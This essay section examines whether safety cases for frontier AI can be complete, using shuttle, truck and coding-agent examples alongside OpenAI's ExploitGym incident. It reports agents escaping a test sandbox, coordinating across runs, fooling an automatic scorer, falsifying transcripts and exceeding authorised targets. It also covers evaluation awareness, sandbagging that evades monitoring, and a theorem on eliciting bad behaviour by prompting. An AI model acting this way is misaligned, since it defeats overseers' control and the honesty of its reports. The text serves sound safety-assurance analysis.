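### Would ordinary safety engineering close the gap?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that writers on frontier AI have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that most of these safety cases justify a deployment after the developer has finished the model, largely by showing that tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers base the argument on design decisions made throughout development as well as on testing.

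Feakins and colleagues say it's unclear which hazards a safety case for a frontier model should include. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as those causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only if it could do that much harm, and who decides. Nobody can check whether a list of hazards is complete until someone has decided what belongs on it.

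Their own example shows that standard practice doesn't solve the problem by itself. The top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument supports it by going through the hazardous events that have been identified. The example includes two of what they say are many such events: deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument doesn't show that the identified events are all the hazardous events. The infusion pump's safety case had the same gap, and a hazard log wouldn't fill it.

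Controls during development could still help with unlisted threats. If developers remove information about dangerous pathogens from the training data, they may block every plan that relies on the model knowing it, even plans no red team has imagined. The shuttle that brakes for any large obstacle works on the same principle. But developers would have to show that the plans depend on the model's own knowledge, since an agent with web access might look the information up. Feakins and colleagues also think the training data is too large for developers to remove this risk completely, so further safeguards have to reduce it and somebody has to accept the risk that remains.

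Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, because safety cases often leave out important threats and evaluators may not notice. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That is a fair point about the history, but it doesn't show that a second, hostile analysis would fail to find omissions. The review of DeepMind's safety case was a small analysis of this kind, and it found several omissions.

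### What developers and regulators require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained an unusually direct completeness requirement. For each capability threshold, the company had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. It also had to argue that none of the threat models it left unevaluated carried substantial risk.

The word "substantial" makes this easier to satisfy than the covering condition, because Anthropic could leave out minor threats. But Anthropic must also judge the size of threats that aren't on the list. Experts can estimate the risk from a threat that somebody considered and set aside, but if nobody has thought of a threat, the company can only argue from how thoroughly it searched.

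DeepMind's framework sets thresholds for chosen categories of risk. This makes it clear what to test, but the reviewers found gaps between the categories. The framework also has to cover models that don't exist yet. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous capability level either. The reviewers question how long this assurance can last, because developers are trying to improve planning and situational awareness, which make a model more useful.

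The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines a fixed list of risks with a search for others. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks from their model. The fixed list prevents a company from omitting the best-known threats, and a regulator can easily check that the company has considered all four. The results of the search are much harder to check, because a company that finds no further risks may have searched well or badly.

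## Why open-ended model behaviour resists exhaustive analysis

A company can always search longer for threats to its model. For the hospital shuttle, a longer search might eventually finish, because the route is short and the vehicle can do only a few things. For a general-purpose model, there are several reasons to doubt that any search would finish. Some are weaker than they seem, and they need different remedies.

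### More prompts than anyone could try

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had run a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts would remain.

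A large number of possible inputs does not by itself prevent exhaustive analysis. A circuit that adds two 10,000-digit binary numbers has about 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible inputs, yet engineers can prove that it always gives the right answer. As in addition on paper, each column depends only on its own two digits and the carry from the column before, so there are eight cases per column. If every column handles its eight cases correctly, the circuit adds every pair of numbers correctly.

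The eight cases are useful because the column provably treats all inputs within a case alike. Nobody seems to have proved a grouping like this for a full-size language model. Grouping prompts by meaning can fail badly, since Angell and colleagues' paraphrases show that rewording a request can change the risk enormously. There is also no guarantee that a model treats all the prompts in a benchmark category alike. Such groupings are hard to establish partly because each token can affect how the model processes every later one, so no small part of a prompt determines the answer the way three digits determine a column's result.

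Dividing all prompts into those that lead to harm and those that don't is exhaustive, but as uninformative as dividing cyberattacks into "conventional" and "novel". To sort a prompt, we would have to work out whether it leads to harm, which is the original problem. Research on the internals of models may eventually find better groups, even with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts.

### No formal definition of harm

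A proof also needs a precise property to prove. Bak and Tran could define an unsafe encounter for ACAS Xu by the distance between two aircraft. "Harmful" has no comparable definition for texts and actions. The same command from the coding agent to delete a folder may do exactly what the customer wanted or cause a disaster.

In practice, developers use a substitute that a computer can calculate. Williams and colleagues had a language model grade responses, using a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and they note that their reported rates reflect the output of these imperfect graders. Such grades are good enough for measuring trends. But a proof that an agent never does anything the grader flags would not show that the agent never misbehaves, because agents can satisfy a grader in ways its designers never intended.

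OpenAI describes an agent whose task in training was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded this. OpenAI adds that the boundary can be hard to draw, because people sometimes want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts.

Developers can define narrower harms more precisely, for instance by requiring that "the agent never sends the password file to an outside server". This requirement could still miss some leaks, since the agent could send the passwords in a different format or mention one in a comment. A claim of safety would then rely on a list of narrow harms, which must still satisfy the covering condition.

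### Harmless parts that add up

A coding agent can leak a password over two sessions that are each safe on their own, by writing the password to a log in one and publishing the log in the other. The number of combinations to check grows rapidly as sequences get longer. If the agent has 1,000 kinds of action, testers can try each one separately in 1,000 tests, but testing every sequence of ten actions would take 10³⁰ tests.

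Somebody can also split a harmful task between two companies' models, so that each model receives only a reasonable request. Both companies could have a sound safety case for their own model, and neither case would cover the combination.

OpenAI says that, in computer security, AI agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into an attack route that people might not notice when they assess each weakness separately. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concludes that monitors have to look at an agent's whole chain of actions. That helps if one agent carries out the whole chain, but a monitor that follows one agent at a time can miss a chain that runs through several.

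Developers can avoid enumerating sequences of steps if they find a rule that any sequence, however long, obeys as long as each step does. One such rule is that a program that has read a secret may not write anything to a public place. This is the same idea as a set of safe states that a control system never leaves. The secrecy rule protects only against leaks, though, and only if somebody labels the secrets correctly.

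### Agents that create new situations

The shuttle barely changes its route by driving along it, whereas the coding agent constantly changes its surroundings by writing files, starting programs and leaving things behind for other agents to find. To list the situations it could face, analysts therefore have to predict what the agents will build.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view. METR evaluates AI models, and its team of three spent six days at OpenAI. Their accounts show that several assumptions about the tests were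 wrong:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the public internet | They reached it on 8 July, and other agents had done so in May |
| Agents in separate runs can't communicate | About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these joined the attack |
| The tasks are possible | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible by mistake |
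| Agents will try to solve the tasks as intended | Many looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer |
| Transcripts record what the agents did | METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated |
| Staff will recognise a serious problem in time | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June but advised that the test didn't need to stop |

OpenAI writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's figure unless they refer to different records. METR also cautions that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

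The first assumption failed. OpenAI (2026) correctly said in an earlier statement that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but the tests were safe only if the models had no access by any route. OpenAI closed one gap on 5 and 6 July and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day.

The failures also reinforced each other. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. An analyst who considered these factors separately could have judged each one tolerable.

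The message board is the clearest example of agents creating a situation themselves. According to METR, one agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. OpenAI thinks the board took the models outside their training conditions.

This undermines statistical estimates too, because they treat runs as independent. If one agent in 10,000 would set up such a board, a developer who tests 1,000 isolated runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 agents sharing some infrastructure sets up a board, and after that the other agents are no longer in the situation the developer tested.

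A smaller incident that month involved Irregular, a company that runs tests for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one test, the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. Either mistake would probably have mattered much less without the other.

OpenAI stresses that the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is a real reason to think customers faced much less risk, though OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the measurement.

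OpenAI then built a new test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement in a situation that OpenAI now tests. In a clarification added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

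### When a model recognises the test

Developers may test a situation on the list without testing the version that arises in use. If a model can tell that it is in a test and behaves differently as a result, the developers have tested "the agent finds a password and takes this for a test", while customers will face "the agent finds a password and takes this for real work". The list leaves out whether the model thinks it is being tested. The shuttle's developers also left out a variable when they confused a person on the road with a detected pedestrian, but here the developers can't simply set the missing variable to the value they want.

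Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned such things in different settings:

| Setting | Says that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about how people oversee or grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests | 1.2% to 26.8% | 62% to 76% |
| Capability tests | None found | 0.8% to 29% |
| Simulated conversations | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Real conversations | 0.018% | 0.12% |

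The model showed that it recognised a test mostly in alignment tests, whose results depend most on honest behaviour. When asked to identify test transcripts, it seems to have relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The simulated conversations did much better and seem to be the most promising remedy for ordinary use, but they can't easily supply situations that are both rare and dangerous.

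The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and says that the model doesn't always verbalise it. Anthropic also reports significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

Reading a model's reasoning can miss most of its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activations suggested it privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Clear awareness appeared in 7.6% of individual turns, but in most of those (6.5% of all turns) it appeared only in the activations, not in the text.

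If a model recognised 99% of tests as tests and behaved perfectly whenever it did, only 100 of 10,000 clean runs would provide evidence about ordinary use. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use would then be 3% instead of 0.03%, and the developers wouldn't know which 100 runs to count.

Real models probably aren't this extreme. A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working, or act on it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, and other results changed little. Ordinary tests may therefore make the model look somewhat too safe. But the model may also spot misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, in which case suppressing that question would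 make it behave worse than it does in real use.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The ExploitGym agents were aware of the automatic scorer, and much of their misconduct consisted of attempts to fool it. A customer's task may have no scorer. Tests can therefore overstate or understate the rate of misconduct in deployment, so a developer can't correct for the bias by adding a safety margin to the measured rate.

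Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a problem for inability arguments because a failed proxy task is evidence of inability only if the model tried. OpenAI found that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. These results weaken the claim that developers would notice if Astra sandbagged, though they don't show that it chooses to do so without such pressure.

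### Does mathematics rule out a complete analysis?

People sometimes argue that a complete analysis is impossible even in principle, citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checking program can always tell whether another program will ever print a password. Suppose one could. Take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden, then prints a password once Q finishes. The new program prints a password if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

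Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. It also assumes that programs may use unlimited time and memory. A model with fixed weights, a limited prompt and a limited answer always stops and has finitely many inputs. Somebody could in principle calculate its answers to all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, so the difficulty is the amount of computation required, which the theorem doesn't cover.

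Rice's theorem seems more relevant to an agent that writes its own programs, because a guard would have to check whatever the agent writes. But the guard doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It can reject every program it can't prove safe, although this means rejecting some harmless ones.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved one and an ill-behaved one with a small weight α. Without a prompt, the model rarely writes anything bad. Each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which source is producing the text, and the weights shift by Bayes' rule.

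Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence in the prompt is 100 times likelier from the ill-behaved source than from the other. After three sentences, the two sources are equally likely. After five, the ill-behaved one is 10,000 times likelier, and the model behaves almost exactly as that source would. If training lowers α to one in a trillion, an attacker needs only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

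The theorem generalises this. Every sentence gets a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the ill-behaved source has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative. There is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

where β measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart from each further sentence. With the figures above and ε = 0.01, this is 4.3, so five sentences are enough.

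Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They trained a second version to behave badly, had it write prompts, and fed these to the original. The original's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, and an opening instruction to behave well delayed this by only about one sentence. They also conjecture, based on some evidence, that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

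The theorem needs stronger assumptions than its common summary, "a prompt can elicit any behaviour that has a non-zero probability", suggests. The ill-behaved source must stay bad after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable however long the text gets. This excludes a source that often recovers after a sentence or two, and a rare random slip if the text before it looks the same as any other text. The theorem also assumes a true score for every sentence, which amounts to a definition of harm that nobody has. In the experiment, the second version of the model only stood in for a real component.

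The result also does not apply to a behaviour that training removes completely, and it covers the model's next sentence rather than what happens in the world. A filter might block the prompt, or the system might ignore the answer. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, though a four-sentence limit would make most products useless.

Where the theorem's assumptions hold, the claim that the model never misbehaves is false, so developers can't prove it by finding a better list of prompts. Their coverage arguments need to support a different claim.

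### Limiting access and damage instead

Developers can often make a claim that doesn't depend on what the model does. For example, if a coding agent works on a copy of a customer's sales database, in a container with no network connection and no credentials for the original, developers can claim that nothing the agent does can change the original records. Engineers can support this claim without predicting the agent's outputs, by listing the ways anything could get out of the container, such as network connections, shared folders, stored credentials and flaws in the container software.

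This approach solves the grouping problem because all the agent's possible outputs meet the same barrier and so form one group. It also does not need a general definition of harm, since it is easy to check that the original records are unchanged. Unlike guaranteed safe AI in its general form, it requires a model of only the barrier, not everything the agent might affect.

Developers can limit the damage in a similar way. An agent that pays for services from a prepaid account of $500 can't spend more than $500, even if it makes a mistake, is defrauded or follows an attacker's instructions. A thousand such agents could lose $500,000, so the limit has to apply to their combined spending.

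This approach fits the broader view in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper notes that work on frontier models has mostly assessed capabilities apart from any particular setting, whereas a safety case traditionally covers a specific application in a specific environment. It proposes making claims about the model one part of an argument about the whole system, which also includes ordinary software, hardware, people and controls such as monitoring.

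The obvious objection to relying on limited access is the Hugging Face incident, in which the limits on OpenAI's test environment failed. The engineers had overlooked what agents could do with a shared service for installing software, and that service had flaws nobody knew about. A model that is good at finding such flaws can get through a barrier that would stop other software, so the claim that nothing gets out has to be re-examined as models improve.

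Even so, the missing item was equipment that engineers could identify and remove. OpenAI at first cut off all outbound network access from the affected research environment, and it removed the service entirely. It cannot similarly remove an unknown class of prompts from a language model. The Cloud Security Alliance observes that the whole escalation ran through one shared piece of infrastructure with more access than it needed, which suggests that a stricter design would have left fewer routes to check. OpenAI also recommends using several independent controls for each purpose and having AI agents continually try to break them, because an unrelated change can open a gap in a previously secure environment.

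Strict limits make an agent less useful. OpenAI's environment had the shared service because some of the work required installing software. The customer also eventually wants to use the agent's code outside the container, where the container can't prevent a hidden flaw from doing damage. A person who reviews the code may miss the flaw, so human review is another way for flawed code to get out.

Limiting a model's access helps least when the text it produces is itself dangerous. A chatbot needs no permissions to explain how to make a weapon or to talk somebody into a bad decision. Access limits might let developers show that the coding agent can't alter the original sales records, but they would still have to study its behaviour to show that its code is safe to use.

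## Detecting and handling situations outside the analysis

Besides limiting access and damage, developers can add a catch-all case to the list: in any other situation, the system detects that something is wrong and moves to a safe state. The list then covers every situation by definition. So did the split of cyberattacks into "conventional" and "novel", but here engineers can test parts of the claim about the leftover category. They have to show that:

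- the detector recognises unlisted situations;
- the system responds before anyone comes to harm;
- it can always reach a safe state.

These three claims replace the claim that the rest of the list is complete.

### An argument for leaving the operating conditions

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through part of such an argument for automated trucks that drive between depots. The trucks' operational design domain includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The claim is that a truck doesn't cause unreasonable risk when it leaves this domain, and it has three subclaims:

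- The truck correctly determines the relevant conditions, such as the type of road and the amount of snow.
- It recognises from these that it has left the domain.
- It then actually carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping.

In the example, the general framework lacks the third subclaim, and the developers add it only when they apply the framework to the trucks. Without it, a truck could detect heavy snow perfectly and keep driving, so even a catch-all argument can have gaps.

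The example is deliberately small, and it has no subclaim about how quickly the truck must stop. Such a subclaim could matter a great deal for the hospital shuttle, which travels about 8 metres per second at 30 km/h and needs about 12 metres to stop with moderate braking. If the detector decides within half a second, the shuttle travels about 16 metres before stopping. If the detector needs three seconds of video, the shuttle travels about 37 metres, which is too far if a child is standing 20 metres ahead.

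### Stopping a shuttle and stopping an agent

The driving standard SAE J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that such a condition is not a safe state if its risk is still above the accepted level.

The shuttle can usually stop safely, because it is slow and its passengers can get off. But if roadworks have diverted oncoming traffic into its lane, stopping leaves it in the path of that traffic. It may have to pull over first, which requires working steering and a place to stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly argues that the capabilities a system must retain depend on the fault, and cites research showing that when and how a vehicle stops affects safety.

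Stopping is much harder for the coding agent. Suppose it is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It has copied half of them and switched the website over when the monitor reports an unlisted situation. If the agent stops, customers can't see half their orders. If it switches back, the orders placed since the switch disappear from the website. If it carries on, it is working in a situation nobody has analysed. It could pause and ask a person, but the website stays broken until that person understands the problem. Habli and colleagues also warn that an organisation's culture can discourage staff from disagreeing with an AI system.

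Developers can create safe states in advance. For example, an agent moving a shop's orders to a new database could copy all the orders first, compare the two databases, and only then switch over. If it stopped before the switch, the shop would still be running on the old database. Other actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so the monitor has to check them before the agent performs them. Showing that a safe state exists therefore requires considering every action the agent can take, which is hard for an agent that can run any command.

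### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the declared operating conditions. The shuttle can check its position and speed, the light and the temperature against written limits. Engineers can verify such rules fairly easily, but the shuttle may still satisfy all of them at the roadworks, because it is on its route, below 30 km/h, in daylight and without snow.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the data a model learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained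 it.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried a simple monitor for each kind of gap on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks the aircraft's position and angle. Another measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejects extreme values. A third looks for unusual values inside the network. They tested these on 2,212 synthetic images and counted an image as an error if the network didn't locate the runway precisely enough:

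| Monitor | Errors it misses (share of all images) | Good results it rejects (share of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, so combining them helped. But together they still missed about half the errors, and the network had correctly handled about three quarters of the images they rejected. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many images for safety-critical use.

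Two of these monitors depend on their own lists, one of operating conditions and the other of image properties. The declared operating conditions also required clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset had no weather records, so the first monitor couldn't check this. The image monitor rejected every image with strong added noise, but caught only about 16% of the errors on images with a medium level of "frosted" blur. This blur probably had little effect on the four properties the monitor measures.

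### Can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper on whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if the gap between the algorithm's error and the lowest achievable error shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. The same rate must hold for every permitted pair of distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar ones. They prove that no algorithm can meet this standard if all pairs are permitted. Under some conditions, no algorithm can meet it even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

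As a simplified example, suppose every training image from the shuttle has a brightness between 40 and 90, and the shuttle then records one at 35. Images this dark may occur in normal service and be missing from the training data by chance, or this one may show a kind of fog that nobody analysed. The training data fit both explanations, but a detector should flag the image only under the second. More data might settle this case, but no amount of data can distinguish every pair of distributions.

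Further assumptions can make detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that an algorithm can succeed if a minimum distance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, then for any chosen accuracy, some fixed number of examples is enough. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough by itself, even for an algorithm that can keep drawing more examples.

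These theorems don't rule out a good detector for a particular system, and Fang and colleagues' theory supports detection when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style. But developers then need evidence about situations nobody has thought of, showing that they differ this much. Such a difference is plausible for a snow-covered road, but less so for the roadworks, where the camera image may show an ordinary road with a few cones and an oncoming van.

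### Current error rates

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that are meant to flag images outside an image classifier's 1,000 classes. They set each detector to accept 95% of the images from those classes, then measured the share of outside images it also accepted. For one strong classifier, the best of 21 detectors wrongly accepted 1.2% of the outside images in a set of plant photographs, but 48% in the hardest of the earlier test sets.

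Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a new test set of 655 images that had been mislabelled as a known class, such as a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. Every practical detector missed at least 51% of these. The set is deliberately hard, since the images had already got past human checks. But the lower figures for the other sets are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results. A developer has to choose one before knowing what the unlisted situations will be.

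The miss rate also depends on the underlying model. On NINCO, a widely used test set, the same strong classifier had a miss rate of 17% with its best detector. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports 42% for its method with a smaller network, and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 61% for a method that compares images with text.

Detectors of this last kind use the names of things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model write about 19,600 such names, and their best model missed 51% of the new test images. When they gave it the correct names, it missed 6%. The model could distinguish most of the images, but the generated list of what else might appear wasn't good enough.

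### When the list and the detector share a blind spot

Suppose one in 1,000 situations that the shuttle meets is unlisted, the detector catches 95% of these, and one in ten of those it misses leads to harm. In a million situations, 1,000 are unlisted and the detector misses 50, so five end in harm, compared with 100 without the detector.

This calculation assumes that the detector recognises forgotten situations as reliably as the ones in its tests. But its developers can only test it on unusual situations that somebody has thought of, such as smoke or snow. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 unlisted situations involve temporary road layouts, which are missing from the hazard log, the training data and the detector's tests. If the detector catches only 10% of these, the result is much worse:

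| Unlisted situations | Number per million | Detector catches | Missed | End in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary road layouts | 400 | 10% | 360 | 36 |
| All others | 600 | 95% | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 61% | 390 | 39 |

Harm is now almost eight times as frequent, although the detector's test results are the same as before. The developers can reduce this risk by asking people who didn't work on the hazard log to choose the detector's tests, ideally from incidents on other routes.

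A more sensitive detector would miss fewer situations, but it would also stop the shuttle more often. At the setting used in the image benchmarks, 5% of ordinary inputs cause a false alarm. For the shuttle, this would mean about 50,000 unnecessary stops in a million situations, compared with 950 justified ones in the first calculation. If one stop in 10,000 caused a rear-end collision, the stops would do about as much harm as the missed situations.

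### Keeping the case valid after release

Figures like these are guesses until the system is in use. To check claims in operation, Loba and colleagues recommend safety performance indicators, a concept from UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. Each indicator ties a claim in the safety case to a measurement with a threshold. For the trucks, indicators could include the share of heavy snowfalls that a truck fails to detect and the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that succeed. The trucks can't count the snowfalls they miss, so the first indicator needs another data source, such as weather station records.

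If a measurement crosses its threshold, the developers look for the cause. They might correct an assumption, restrict the operating conditions, change the sensors or restructure the argument. Loba and colleagues expect many early violations to require changes only to assumptions or thresholds, not to the argument's structure. Changing a threshold is reasonable if it was a guess, but a developer under commercial pressure could relax it every time the vehicles exceed it. Somebody outside the project should therefore approve such changes.

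Developers can also use an indicator to monitor how complete the hazard log is. The shuttle's developers could track the share of incidents and justified emergency stops that fit no case in the log, and investigate if it exceeds 5%. The measured share will probably be an underestimate, because a situation that is not in the log and that the detector misses may leave no record unless it causes harm.

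A safety case can also state the conditions under which it lapses. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) emphasises that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. The shuttle's case could lapse when its route changes or the council approves roadworks along it, and the coding agent's case could lapse when the agent gets a new model, tool or permission. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a company that builds on another firm's language model may not control when that model changes, or even be notified. Each lapse condition also needs a planned response, such as taking the system offline within a day, as in Barrett and colleagues' cyber argument.

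People may not notice in time that a condition no longer holds. In a dynamic safety case, software links the claims to live data and warns the developers when the data no longer support a claim. Cârlan and colleagues proposed this for frontier AI in 2024, and Lee and colleagues build on the idea with a pipeline that updates the case after each round of testing. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) proposes that autonomous systems evaluate their own safety cases while running, because some claims can't be made definite before then. For example, on the way to a junction, the shuttle could check that every sensor it needs there is working.

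Such software can detect that a stated claim has failed, but people still have to add missing claims, and incident reports help them do this. After the shuttle meets the roadworks, its developers should add the situation to the hazard log and the recordings to the detector's tests, and find out why the original analysis missed it. They should give justified alarms as much attention as accidents, because an alarm that stops the shuttle safely reveals a missing case without anyone getting hurt.

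No developer seems to have published an example from 2025 or 2026 of revising an assurance case because of its operating record. OpenAI changed its test environment and added a new test after the Hugging Face incident, but these were not changes to a published assurance case. There is little public evidence about whether, or how quickly, developers update their safety cases.
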